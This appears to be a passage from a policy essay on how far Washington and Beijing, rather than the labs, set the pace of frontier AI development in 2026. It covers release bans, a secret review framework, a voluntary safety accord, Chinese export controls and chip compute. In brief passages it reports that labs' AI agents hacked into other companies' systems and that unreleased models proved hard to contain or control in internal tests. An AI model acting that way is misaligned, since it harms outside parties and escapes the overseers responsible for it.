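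The directive covered access to the two models, not the training of new ones. Anthropic kept the models, its chips and its researchers, and could go on building Fable 5.1, which it released on 1 September. The ban might still have slowed that work in two ways. Anthropic lost 19 days of sales of its best products, although its quarterly revenue still more than doubled. AI also writes most of the company's code, so research would have suffered if the ban on foreign nationals applied to its own foreign staff. Any delay was probably short, but nobody outside the company can say whether Fable 5.1 would otherwise have arrived in August.

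### GPT-5.6

OpenAI intended to release GPT-5.6 to the public on 26 June, while Fable was still offline. It had shown officials the model's capabilities and its launch plans. At their request, it first released the model only to a small group of trusted partners and told the government who they were. Altman announced the change as "bad news". On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI to launch the model broadly.

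This time officials acted without a directive, after OpenAI had built the model but before the public had it. Adam Conner writes in the Center for American Progress article that OpenAI had certainly taken note of what happened to Anthropic. That seems likely, but OpenAI had already promised its cooperation when Trump signed the order, so fear may not be the whole explanation. OpenAI could also have had a commercial reason to agree, because limiting the model to a few partners for twelve days in the middle of a race would hurt its business much less than a ban like the one on Fable.

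The delay was too short to provide much evidence about the pace of development. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, eight weeks after the broad launch of GPT-5.6, and its engineers could work on the next model without waiting for that launch.

### The unpublished framework and the December deadlines

Trump had ordered officials to design a voluntary review by 1 August, and CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported that they had finished. But Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, found that the White House would not disclose what was in the framework, who had seen it or when companies would use it. The framework was still secret in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In mid-October Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, was still asking which models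 it covered and whether it stopped labs from sharing models with foreign governments. There was no sign of a published text by early December.

Some secrecy is reasonable, because the details of a hacking test could help hackers. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests that officials keep such tests classified but publish a threshold of computing power or capability, so that developers know whether the review applies to them. The secrecy also makes it hard to judge how much the government influences when models are released. Four American labs released models within the same 72 hours in early September, but this is only weak evidence that no long queue was holding them back, because a review that began early enough would not show in the release dates.

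The deadlines that the White House announced in December belong to a separate arrangement, the safety accord of 29 September, formally called the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Duball describes it as self-regulation in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The accord was another response to events at the labs. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that the administration was under growing scrutiny after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had hacked into other companies' systems. Congressional elections were five weeks away, and in a September poll 55 percent of respondents said it would be good to slow AI development.

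On 3 December the administration's AI task force met the six signatories. The companies are to form internal teams to monitor model safety, hire external auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by the end of the year. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that they also committed to having minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, and aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, notes that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

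None of these commitments limits training. When Trump announced the accord, he also repeated his support for building data centres quickly. That support is more likely to affect the pace of development than anything else he said that day.

| Case | What prompted it | Who moved first | What the government did | Effect on the pace of development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's order, October 2023 | Spread of powerful models after ChatGPT | OpenAI | Required reports on tests and clusters | None visible |
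| Its repeal, January 2025 | Trump's election | Government | Ended the reporting duties | None visible |
| Pentagon dispute, from autumn 2025 | Talks about GenAI.mil | Pentagon | Demanded unrestricted lawful use, then blacklisted Anthropic | None visible |
| Order 14409, June 2026 | Mythos | Anthropic | Planned a voluntary review | None visible |
| Fable 5, June 2026 | Reported jailbreak | Anthropic, then Amazon | Banned use by foreign nationals | Probably small: 19 days offline, training not covered |
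| GPT-5.6, June 2026 | OpenAI's preview for officials | OpenAI | Asked for a limited first release | Probably none: public launch 12 days late |
| Safety accord, September 2026 | Hacking by the labs' own agents | OpenAI and Anthropic | Agreed voluntary controls and audits | None so far |

### Models that never reach the gate

The ban on Fable only kept customers from using something that already existed. It did not direct Anthropic's work, as officials might have done by telling the company to pause its next training run, move researchers between projects or build a model for a purpose it had not chosen.

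The difference between leading and reacting matters more if the labs do not sell their best models. On 24 November Axios reported, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that Anthropic and OpenAI had models far more powerful than their public ones, which had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed that the strongest models could be released safely. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

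A government that controls releases may be controlling models that the labs have already surpassed. The review in Order 14409 has the same weakness. Its 30 days depend on a planned release to trusted partners, so a model that a lab keeps for its own use would not trigger the review unless the lab volunteered it for inspection during development. Meanwhile, the lab could use that model to write code and run experiments for its successor. Very strict release controls might encourage labs to keep models internal, because a lab that expected a long delay would have less reason to prepare a model for the public.

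A lab could not go on this way indefinitely, because it needs sales to pay for compute and an unreleased model earns nothing directly. OpenAI told Axios that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe and that the company might slow down or hold back. If either company stopped training because of what its staff had seen, the decision would be its own and would have little to do with the government's power over releases.

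### Soft nationalization in stages

The Cairo Review describes all this as soft nationalization, in which the state gradually gains authority over labs that stay privately owned. It expects the first stage to be visibility, with labs required to report on their models, computing clusters and accidents. The second stage, conditional permission, would give officials access to training runs and let them restrict some releases and help decide who may use the riskiest models. In the third, operational integration, labs would develop some models in secret for the state, give it priority and let it direct part of their computing capacity. Washington would seriously consider taking over a lab only if these measures failed or after a crisis.

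The likely result, in this view, would resemble the defence industry, with private owners, security clearances and a government that gets priority in an emergency. Washington might go further if a model crossed a widely recognized danger threshold, a lab made a large advance without officials noticing, the armed forces came to depend on frontier models, or China made a breakthrough. Some politicians have shown early interest in public ownership. In June Trump raised the idea of public stakes in leading labs, after his administration had taken one in the chipmaker Intel, and a draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn mentions "potential nationalization". An outright takeover would raise difficult questions about compensation, competition law and the constitution, so The Cairo Review expects the government to proceed indirectly.

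This account is right that the state has gained authority without buying anything, but its stages match the order of events less well. Biden's reporting rules clearly belonged to the visibility stage, and Trump abolished them. In February 2026, before the government had ever restricted a model's release, Hegseth threatened to compel Anthropic's service, a step that belongs with operational integration. When Anthropic refused, he pushed it out of military work instead of deepening the relationship, although other officials kept discussing Mythos with the company. The stages are therefore more useful as a list of powers Washington might acquire than as a forecast of their order.

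Most of these powers also would not change the pace of development. Only a veto over training runs and control of the labs' computing capacity could change it, and there is no public evidence that Washington has used either against an American lab.

### Licensing in practice

Conner describes the same events as a licensing system that the government refuses to call one. He accepts that no single step created it, but argues that together the steps let the president decide, without explicit authority from Congress, what standards a new model must meet, who gets it early and when everyone else may have it. The criticism does not come only from Trump's opponents. *What Should Be Done* (2026), published by the Foundation for American Innovation on the day of the limited GPT-5.6 launch, says its author had called the order an involuntary licensing system from the start. Just Security points out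 that the order rules out mandatory licences but creates the government benchmark that a mandatory system would need.

GPT-5.6 is the best evidence for Conner's view, because its developer held the finished model until the government cleared it. Fable is a weaker example, because Anthropic launched it without waiting for permission and officials stepped in only afterward. The system also lacks the published criteria and right of appeal that an ordinary licensing authority provides. Conner would reply that this makes it more dangerous, because a president could hold up one company's model while clearing a competitor's, or give his own party early access before an election. He presents these as possibilities, not as things that have happened.

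Conner, like Anthropic, does not oppose the power itself. His complaint is about who holds it and under what rules. He accepts that the action over Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. He wants Congress to let the president restrict a model temporarily, with mandatory disclosure and court review. Even if he is right, such a licence covers the release of models, not their development.

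### A state catching up

Improvised vetoes can also be a sign of weakness. With a working licensing system in June, officials would have examined Fable before its release instead of acting afterwards on a reported warning from Amazon. They would not have needed a ban on foreign nationals to deal with a jailbreak that an American could use just as well. They reversed the ban within three weeks, and they asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 five weeks before their own framework was due. Brennan Center (2026) called the Fable ban "chaotic" and a possible preview of how the administration would regulate AI. The Cairo Review, despite its talk of stages, also concludes that officials, labs and cloud companies appear to have improvised the decision.

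This describes June 2026 more convincingly. Conner's description may fit the months since August better, when officials finally had a procedure, but that is impossible to check because the framework is secret.

A state that starts late can still catch up, and the American government has been reacting faster. Biden's order came eleven months after ChatGPT, and Trump's came about two months after Anthropic announced Mythos. The Commerce Department acted within days of Fable's release, and officials had access to GPT-5.6 before the public did. These intervals aren't fully comparable, since an executive order takes longer to draft than a directive or a private request. But officials had more contact with the labs to build on each time, and they may well want to see models during training next. Order 14409 already invites developers to bring them models in development. If that became a requirement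 and officials could say no, the government would go from controlling releases to helping set the pace of development.

### Where the government moved first

The Pentagon dispute is the clearest recent exception to the view that Washington reacts to the labs. Anthropic had kept the same two restrictions throughout its work for the department, and no new model or accident prompted Hegseth to act. He sought authority over how the military uses AI. The repeal of Biden's order is another exception, because it fulfilled an election promise. GPT-5.6 fits the view only partly. OpenAI had built the model before officials asked for anything, but officials acted before the launch.

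The sequence of events can also hide the government's influence. Anthropic limited access to Mythos in April 2026 without any known government order. After its earlier fight with the Pentagon, it may have expected trouble if it released a powerful hacking tool to everyone. If so, the company moved first partly because of what it thought Washington would do, and the reactive account overstates Anthropic's role in the decision, although the choice to build Mythos would still have been the company's.

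The export controls of October 2022 are the strongest counterexample to the view that Washington reacts to the labs. Washington restricted China's access to advanced chips nearly two months before ChatGPT appeared, so it cannot have been responding to the chatbot boom. The controls also applied to chips, which labs need to train models, whereas the action against Fable applied to a model that Anthropic had already trained.

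## How far Beijing directs China's AI companies

Even if Washington mostly reacts to its labs, Beijing could still be driving the race. It has more ways than Washington to make a company obey, but there is much less evidence that it has used them to set the pace of frontier AI. Many Americans nevertheless assume that China's AI effort is a government project and that its companies are private only in name.

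### The case for command

The timing of China's AI plan is a good argument for state direction. In July 2017, the State Council set the goal of making China a world leader in AI by 2030. This was more than five years before the release of ChatGPT and seven and a half years before that of DeepSeek's R1. The plan also had a deadline, which President Trump's AI Action Plan lacks. But the goal specifies a rank rather than a capability, and a country could reach that rank by using AI more widely than anyone else as well as by building the strongest model.

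Military-civil fusion also suggests that Beijing directs the companies. Segal describes it as a comprehensive plan, developed over the last decade, to get technologies with both civilian and military uses to the People's Liberation Army faster. He sees "little question that the Chinese Communist Party is in command", though he grants that the interests of the companies and the state do not always overlap.

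The labs' known military ties are weaker than this policy would suggest. The Cairo Review finds no evidence that Chinese labs have been deeply involved in the country's military-industrial complex. American labs, by contrast, supply the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, and Anthropic has placed engineers inside the National Security Agency to help with cyber operations against China. This comparison may understate the Chinese labs' military role, because several of them let anyone download their models, and the army could use those without a contract. But such use would not mean that the army had directed the models' development.

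Officials have other ways to control a lab. Developers must register models with the authorities and comply with data rules and cybersecurity reviews, and officials can pass on instructions informally through the party. Dan Wang, writing in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, thinks the heads of DeepSeek and other labs can never forget how regulators turned on Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, in 2020. Outsiders can't easily measure this influence, because a founder who guesses what officials want never needs an order. Fear is probably better at stopping companies than at speeding them up, since it may keep a founder from criticizing a regulator but doesn't help his engineers train a better model.

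The Cairo Review makes a similar point about outright takeovers. The best Chinese labs depend on engineers who could leave, on open research and on commercial customers. A lab that lost its researchers and answered mainly to bureaucrats could fall behind even with privileged access to state computing. Beijing clearly has the power to take over a lab, but this risk gives it a reason not to.

### AGI in the official plans

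Beijing's plans give AGI little attention, which may be a sign that the party is not directing a race to build it. The AI+ Initiative, which Transformer calls China's most comprehensive blueprint for AI, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. Like the Internet+ initiative of 2015, it is meant to spread a technology through existing industries, and its most urgent aims are to boost the economy and deal with demographic problems. The 15th Five-Year Plan, published in March 2026 and covering 2026 to 2030, does mention AGI, but its promise to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence" sounds more like a research topic than a target.

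Translation can make Chinese references to AGI look more ambitious than they are. The Chinese term, 通用人工智能, is closer to "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which suggests a technology with many uses as much as a machine that matches human abilities. The National Development and Reform Commission, China's top economic planning body, has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet.

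Matt Sheehan, who studies China at the Carnegie Endowment, told Transformer that the party has long asked what AI can do for its economic, political and social goals over the next five years. In his view, AI+ fits the way officials imagined the technology six years ago. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, emphasizes resources more. China has fewer advanced chips and less capital, so it would make little sense for its labs to focus entirely on scaling up models. Spreading AI through the economy suits a country with strong industry and plenty of specialized data.

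These explanations are compatible, but they differ on how Beijing would respond to having more chips. If Sheehan is right, Beijing's priorities come from a settled view of what AI is for, and more chips might not change them. If Ng's reason matters more, Beijing could well become interested in AGI once it had the chips.

Public plans could also leave out a secret programme. They are better evidence of how the government uses its ordinary money and officials, which seems rather similar to Washington's approach. According to Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke in The Wire China, Beijing redoubled its promotion of AI adoption after Chinese labs had matched Western models, Zhipu with GLM-4 in early 2024 and DeepSeek with V3 late that year. A 2024 party resolution on reform also led to a law, passed in April 2025, that promised private companies stronger protection. The promotion and the law both suggest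 that the government is trying to make use of successful companies.

### The tools of steering

The Cairo Review describes China's system as "state steering" rather than "nationalization". The simplest steering tool is procurement. The 15th Five-Year Plan provides for the government to buy computing services, and public bodies that buy AI create a market for the products they want. This tends to favour applications over frontier research, because a city buying hospital software will usually choose a cheap, reliable product over the strongest model.

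The government also influences AI companies through state-owned firms, which act as their customers and partners. The agency that supervises the largest state-owned firms has pushed them to invest more in computing, support the use of AI in industry and coordinate work on robots. A private lab that wants to sell to a state power company must therefore fit its product to a plan it did not set, though it can keep its owners and research programme.

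Subsidized compute could affect the pace more directly. Beijing has introduced policies to increase the supply of compute and data for small and medium-sized firms as well as large ones, but spreading compute across firms advances the frontier less than concentrating it. Under Li Gan's square-root formula, if five labs had equal amounts of compute and the government gave it all to one of them, that lab would advance about 2.2 times as fast as before. A government that wanted AGI quickly would therefore have reason to concentrate compute. Transformer reported in May 2026 that Beijing had made no concerted move to do so, which is better evidence of its intentions than the wording of a plan.

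Technical standards are a less visible way to direct companies. If officials require models to pass certain evaluations or run on Chinese equipment, every lab, whoever owns it, must design for those requirements. Finally, the state can finance projects through investment funds, bonds and banks. Al Majalla finds that state-backed and state-owned bodies play a much larger part in financing and building AI infrastructure in China than in the United States.

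Together these tools give officials a good deal of influence over where companies use AI and what equipment they use. They are less suited to deciding what a lab should try next, because that may depend on its engineers' latest experiment.

### What the labs want and what they can spend

Kyle Chan of Brookings finds that Chinese developers are racing mainly on efficiency, adoption and physical integration (building AI into robots and other machines). He attributes this both to constraints on the industry and to Beijing's policy, so his finding doesn't show whether the companies or the government chose this direction. A lab that is short of chips will look for efficient methods without being told to. Physical integration owes more to the state, since it is close to the goals of AI+, although China's many factories would probably give companies a market for it anyway.

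The heads of Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu all say they want AGI, but the party's main AI plan does not include that goal. This is hard to explain if the party sets these executives' goals.

But they may not all mean the same thing by AGI. Zhu Songchun, who leads the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, doubts that ever larger language models will lead to it. He and Andrew Yao, the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, argue that true AGI needs a body to act in the physical world. A researcher who believes this could sincerely pursue AGI by working on robots, which is also what Beijing wants.

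The companies have much less money than their American rivals. Caixin Global's *Tech Brief Nov 10* (2025) puts American private investment in AI in 2024 at 11.7 times China's. Segal's American total is just over $109 billion, which implies a little more than $9 billion for China. The gap was much smaller over 2013 to 2024 as a whole, for which Al Majalla gives totals of $471 billion and $119 billion, a ratio of about four to one. Even counting what a large company like Alibaba spends from its own profits, a Chinese founder who wants AGI probably can't pursue it the way OpenAI does.

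### The data-centre programme

The state may soon supply some of the missing money. The Decoder's *Beijing's $295 billion AI buildout would require 80 percent domestic chips* summarizes a Bloomberg report that the planning commission is drafting a five-year programme for a national network of data centres. Two state-owned carriers, China Mobile and China Telecom, would operate most of them. Government bonds and state investment funds would provide most of the money, and bank loans and private capital would provide the rest. Bloomberg's sources were unnamed people familiar with the discussions, according to Tom's Hardware's *China drafts $295 billion plan to build national AI data center grid*, so the final programme may differ.

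The sum comes to $59 billion a year, about six times the estimate for Chinese private AI investment in 2024. If the programme goes ahead, the case that the state is paying for the country's AI will be much stronger in China than in the United States. The programme is not enormous by American standards, though. Companies spent more than $300 billion on data centres and other infrastructure for frontier AI in 2025, and Anthropic's future commitments are about three times the Chinese total.

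The state clearly chose this programme, but perhaps not for the sake of AGI. Ma (2026), in *Are Data Centers the Solution to China’s Renewables Excess Capacity?*, points to an energy plan Beijing released in late June, which calls for connecting data centres to green power. He thinks the government wants data centres partly as customers for surplus renewable electricity. That would be a sensible reason to build them even if nobody expected AI to improve much.

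The network's effect on frontier AI development will depend on who gets to use it. It will mostly spread AI through the economy if factories, universities and hundreds of small firms rent the compute, but it could support a national AGI project if officials reserve most of it for one lab. The Five-Year Plan's provisions on monitoring and dispatching compute nationally would make reserving compute this way easier, so the network could give Beijing a power over the pace of frontier AI development that it doesn't yet have.

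The requirement that 80 percent of the technology be Chinese fits poorly with a rush to AGI. American restrictions already limit the labs' access to the best chips, and Beijing limits it further by steering them towards domestic ones. Dan Wang expects Chinese chips to take at least another decade to come close to the leading American products. A lasting supply that no foreign government can cut off may be worth the wait, but until then the labs have to train models on worse equipment or find ways around the rule. This is the clearest case of Beijing affecting the pace of frontier AI against the labs' wishes, and for now it slows them down.

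### The gap with American labs

Dan Wang estimated in a piece published on 12 November 2026 that American labs lead China's by six to nine months and that the United States has roughly seven times as much compute. He does not explain how he arrived at either number. Segal gives the United States about 75 percent of the world's computing-cluster performance in May 2025 and China 15 percent, a ratio of five to one. The two ratios may not measure the same thing, but they are consistent with Wang's view that the compute gap is widening.

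Some test results suggest a shorter lag. Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October, 50 days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, reports that Moonshot's model overtook OpenAI's on the index of Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm. The American labs then released their next models within four weeks.

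An index like this averages many tests, so a lab can match a rival's average while remaining behind on the hardest work. It also covers only models that outsiders can use, and OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly have much stronger unreleased ones. The real gap between the labs is therefore probably longer than 50 days, and six to nine months is plausible.

Even a nine-month lag is surprisingly short if compute matters as much as most people in the industry think. In Gan's model, a lab that is identical to its rival except for having a seventh of the compute advances only about 38 percent as fast, so it falls about seven months further behind every year. If Chinese labs have stayed within nine months for some time, they must be making up the difference in other ways. Dan Wang mentions better algorithms and distillation. Labs can pursue both without a government to concentrate the country's resources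 for them.

### The October export controls

Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* reports that officials had been discussing limits on foreign access to China's most advanced models since June 2026. Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu took part in the talks. The options ranged from light registration to keeping the best future models in China. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) partly links Beijing's worries to Anthropic's Mythos, which had shown how much AI could help with cyberattacks. If so, an American company's model helped prompt a rule in Beijing, as it had in Washington.

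On 16 October the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to China's export catalogue. The catalogue bans the export of some technologies and restricts the export of a longer list (CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export*, 2025). The proposed bans would cover models trained on the most sensitive national data and agents that serve critical infrastructure, defence and core government work (English wording in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls*, 2026).

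The restricted list is more relevant to the commercial labs. Rong Zhihui, a Chinese magazine journalist, lists the thresholds for large models in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (2026). A model's core technology falls under the restrictions if the model meets any one of three conditions:

- its computation reaches 10^26 operations;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training;
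- it ranks among the ten most capable in the world.

The third threshold depends on how a lab ranks against its competitors. A lab can come under the controls by improving its model enough to enter the top ten, then drop out of the top ten when others overtake it.

China treats a restricted model differently depending on how foreigners get it. Xinhua reporters Xie and Huang (2026) give the commerce ministry's explanation in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*.

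| How a restricted model reaches users abroad | Treatment in the draft |
|---|---|
| Through a website, an app or an interface for other software | Not covered |
| As a download that the company has already made public | Not covered |
| As a new open release | Licence, almost automatic |
| On the company's own cloud servers abroad | Can qualify for an automatic licence |
| On other servers abroad | Export licence required |

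The draft rules seem intended mainly to let Beijing know what leaves the country and stop a few especially sensitive transfers, rather than to keep its best AI away from the United States. A lab would need an ordinary licence to install an unpublished model on one foreign customer's servers, but could get almost automatic permission to publish the same model for everybody, including the Pentagon.

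The state decided to impose export controls, but companies had some say in their form. In CCTV News' *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), the Commerce Ministry's spokesperson said officials had listened to the main companies before publishing the draft. The result was close to the mildest option from the summer talks. The companies' influence may explain this, but the government also had its own reasons to want Chinese models used abroad.

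Companies had to start registering exports of the listed technologies immediately, before the rules were final. Six days later, an account linked to the state broadcaster announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the process for releasing models openly and licensing them abroad. ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) points out that people abroad were already using DeepSeek's models, so the approval did not open a new market. *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) reports that the same account assured AI companies they could commercialize their products as usual.

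In her Straits Times opinion column *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), Catherine Thorbecke argues that Beijing is not cutting off open models but is making clear that it can. That seems right, since officials could stop granting licences automatically. But the controls concern what happens to a model outside China. Like the American ban on Fable, they would restrict the finished model and leave the lab free to train the next one.

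### The sale of Manus

Beijing has intervened more forcefully over who may own an AI company. Manus, an AI agent developed in China, drew worldwide attention in spring 2025. The company behind it moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore that summer, and in December Meta announced that it would buy the company for $2 billion to $2.5 billion. Within two weeks, several Chinese ministries began investigating. In April 2026, the planning commission's office for security reviews of foreign investment prohibited the deal and told the parties to undo it. Manus said in August that it was independent again.

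The companies had agreed on the sale, but the Chinese government overruled them, even though Manus had already moved to Singapore. Rong thinks the case did much to turn an improvised response into permanent rules. New regulations on outbound investment took effect on 1 July. Rong says they control AI companies' people and shares, while the export catalogue defines which technologies the state regards as core assets.

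Blocking a sale doesn't determine what a company builds, but it could affect the pace of AI development by changing how much people invest. Investors in young companies often hope to sell to a larger one, and American technology giants are among the few buyers that can pay billions. If founders and investors conclude that such sales are now impossible, some may put less into Chinese start-ups or move abroad before they have anything the government would want to review. Others may wait for a stock-market listing, as Zhipu's investors did. It is too early to tell which reaction will be more common, but neither would help a government that wanted its labs to reach AGI as soon as possible.

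### Moonshot and Alibaba in autumn 2026

Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model in July and trained it further to build K3.1 Pro, which has about 3 trillion parameters, well over the threshold in the draft controls. Moonshot announced the new model on 23 October, a week after the draft came out, and promised to publish its weights (the parameters, which let others run the model themselves) on 4 November. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported on 5 November that they were available. The draft controls do not seem to have delayed the release.

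Everything outsiders can see of this launch looks like a company's decision. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* advertises progress in coding, 3D modelling and financial research, all of which customers pay for. Its competitors are largely Chinese too. Franzen lists Xiaomi and DeepSeek, as well as Meta and OpenAI, among the developers whose models it overtook, so Chinese labs may be hurrying because of competition, as American ones are.

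*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot also cut hacking data before releasing the weights. The company may have done this as its own precaution, or it may have expected trouble over hacking and acted before anyone asked, since officials had recently named malicious code as a reason for the export controls. The same uncertainty applies to Anthropic's decision to restrict Mythos.

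Alibaba, by contrast, launched its flagship Qwen4-Max in mid-November without publishing the weights. Commercial reasons are enough to explain the decision, since a company that withholds the weights of its best model can charge everyone who uses it. The draft controls make open releases easy, so they give little reason to withhold the weights. None of this rules out official advice.

The wider preference for open models raises the same problem. Luong (2026) writes in *Two Loops*, a paper for the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, that China "has opted to go all in" on open-source AI, as if the country had made one choice. In her account, wide use of the models leads to improvements, which lead to wider use, and this strengthens Chinese industry. BOFIT (2026), a research institute of the Bank of Finland, gives the simpler explanation that Chinese developers publish their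 models to win users and hope to earn money from cloud services and support.

Luong is probably right that open models benefit the state, but that doesn't show that the state ordered companies to release them. At the Shanghai AI conference in July 2026, where President Xi again praised open source, lab leaders said that the government had not pressed them to close their models (Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*), though they could hardly have complained in public if it had. For now, the companies and the party both want open models, so we can't tell from this policy which of them is in charge. It would be easier to tell if Beijing decided that a model was too valuable to give away and its developer disagreed.

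### Whether China has a state AGI programme

China very probably had no large state-directed AGI programme in early December 2026. The state was steering the use of AI, planning much of the infrastructure, and claiming a veto over foreign ownership and some exports, but private companies were still deciding which frontier models to build and when.

Secrecy limits how confident anyone outside China can be, but a large programme would be harder to hide than a small one. A small team could study AGI in a military institute for years without foreigners hearing of it, and party leaders could have a plan ready for an emergency. A programme meant to overtake OpenAI and Anthropic would need a large share of China's best chips and researchers, which are scarce enough that the other labs would notice the loss.

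Suppose an analyst puts the chance that such a programme exists at 10 percent and the chance of a false alarm at 5 percent. If outsiders would detect the concentration of chips 90 percent of the time, seeing no sign of it should lower the estimate to about 1 percent. If they would detect it only half the time, the estimate falls to between 5 and 6 percent. So even poor visibility justifies some confidence that no programme exists, but how much depends on how well outsiders can track China's chips, which nobody knows exactly.

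The Cairo Review predicts that Beijing would begin taking control of AI companies through tighter licensing, compulsory government access to models, controlled allocation of compute, partnerships with state firms or national laboratories, and restrictions on foreign use. It would seize a company last, if at all. Some of these measures already exist in a mild form, and they are almost as likely in a country that only wants to spread AI safely through its economy. A new export rule, for example, is therefore weak evidence of a secret AGI project.

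Better signs of state direction would be steps that are hard to explain any other way. Officials might give one lab most of the new data-centre network, or exempt it from buying Chinese chips. Its rivals would then have trouble renting compute and might release models less often. Leading researchers from several companies might move to the same employer and stop publishing. It would also be hard to explain commercially if DeepSeek or Moonshot, after years of giving models away, stopped releasing anything while buying more chips.

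Such signs would appear only after the decision, perhaps many months later. The Cairo Review suggests that Beijing could turn to harder measures if a lab became indispensable and resisted guidance, if an AI system caused a major accident, or if a crisis broke out over Taiwan. Perhaps the most important trigger would be evidence that American labs had crossed a dangerous threshold while China still depended on private firms with other priorities. The Chinese state would then take control of its labs in response to what an American company had built.

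## How control of advanced chips could put states in charge

A government that wanted to set the pace of AI development would do better to control chips than finished models. Labs need chips to train models, and no frontier lab manufactures its own. Even Google, which designs some chips, depends on other companies' factories. The chip supply chain has six main parts, and a handful of companies dominate each.

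| Part of the chain | What it contributes | Dominant companies | Country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | The plan of the processor, and software for programming it | Nvidia | United States |
| Lithography machines | Machines that print circuit patterns on silicon wafers with light | ASML | Netherlands |
| Fabrication | Processors, built up in layers on the wafers | TSMC | Taiwan |
| Memory | High-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor fast enough to keep it busy | SK Hynix and Samsung | South Korea |
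| Packaging | A single unit that joins processor and memory | TSMC | Taiwan |
| Data centres | Power, cooling and networks that let thousands of chips work together | Amazon, Microsoft and Google | United States |

The chip supply chain is most constrained in the middle, where chips are manufactured. Only ASML sells the machines that print the finest patterns, and even a company with an excellent new design has to wait for factory capacity. ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) reports that manufacturing capacity, advanced packaging and memory have all struggled to keep up with demand for AI. Data centres are a much weaker chokepoint because any country with money and electricity can build one, although a lab can't use one without chips.

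Governments can control advanced chips far more tightly than ideas or code. Rivals learned from o1 that reasoning models worked, and no border control could have prevented that. A stolen model can be copied, whereas every smuggled chip has to be bought, carried across a border and supplied with power. Restricting chips also requires compliance from a few companies rather than thousands of researchers.

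No country controls the whole chip supply chain, however. The United States can restrict what TSMC ships from Taiwan to China through its foreign direct product rule, which claims authority over certain goods that companies make abroad with American technology. Chipmaking machines are harder to control without allies. In December 2026 Congress was considering the MATCH Act, which would restrict sales and servicing of equipment from ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron, and give partner governments 150 days to bring their own controls into line. The Dutch could lose from such restrictions, since ASML expects about 20 percent of this year's revenue to come from China, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026).

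### From chips to training time

Imagine a training run of 5 × 10^26 operations, the individual calculations that a computer performs to train a model. Suppose each chip can do 10^15 operations a second, roughly what Nvidia's H200 can manage at a precision common in training. In practice the lab gets 40 percent of that, because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. In 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds, one chip completes

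10^15 × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10^21 operations

Dividing the size of the run by this figure gives about 160,000 chips. A lab with a seventh as many, about 23,000, would need 630 days for the same run.

The one-seventh figure comes from Dan Wang's estimate, in Freedom Frequency, of the gap between American and Chinese compute. The five-to-one ratio from Segal's figures would shorten the run to 450 days. Both ratios compare countries, so the calculation assumes that a Chinese lab gets the same share of its country's chips as an American lab does, though it could get a larger share. To match an American lab that has a tenth of all American compute, a Chinese lab would need 70 percent of China's at Wang's ratio, or half at Segal's. It would probably need the government's help to get that much.

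A sensible lab would train a smaller model rather than wait 630 days for one that its competitors had finished in 90, so a shortage of chips is likely to produce weaker models more than late ones. The 630-day figure also holds only if progress depends on compute alone. By Li Gan's square-root formula, an advance that takes the leader 90 days takes a lab with a seventh of the compute about 238 days, which is still a serious handicap but a much smaller one.

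Better algorithms weaken the link further. A method that needed a seventh of the operations would let the smaller lab finish in 90 days. But if the larger lab learned the same method, it could do the old run in 13 days or use its chips for a far bigger one. An efficient algorithm closes the gap only while the smaller lab alone has it, which may not be long because researchers publish their work and change jobs.

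Distillation helps the follower more than the leader. The student model can learn from finished answers and skip some of the hard work of discovering how to produce them. But distillation requires access to a teacher model that is already better. If American labs start keeping their best models for internal use, Chinese labs will have less to distil, and their shortage of chips will matter more.

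### The controls of October 2022

The best historical test of chip controls began on 7 October 2022, when the Biden administration required licences for exporting certain advanced chips, and equipment for making them, to China. Transformer, citing a report by *WIRED*, attributes the main work on the controls to several people who had overlapped at CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, and in the White House's science office, including Jason Matheny and two later White House technology advisers, Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan. The administration's strategy came partly from concern about AGI and the belief that it would bring a decisive strategic advantage.

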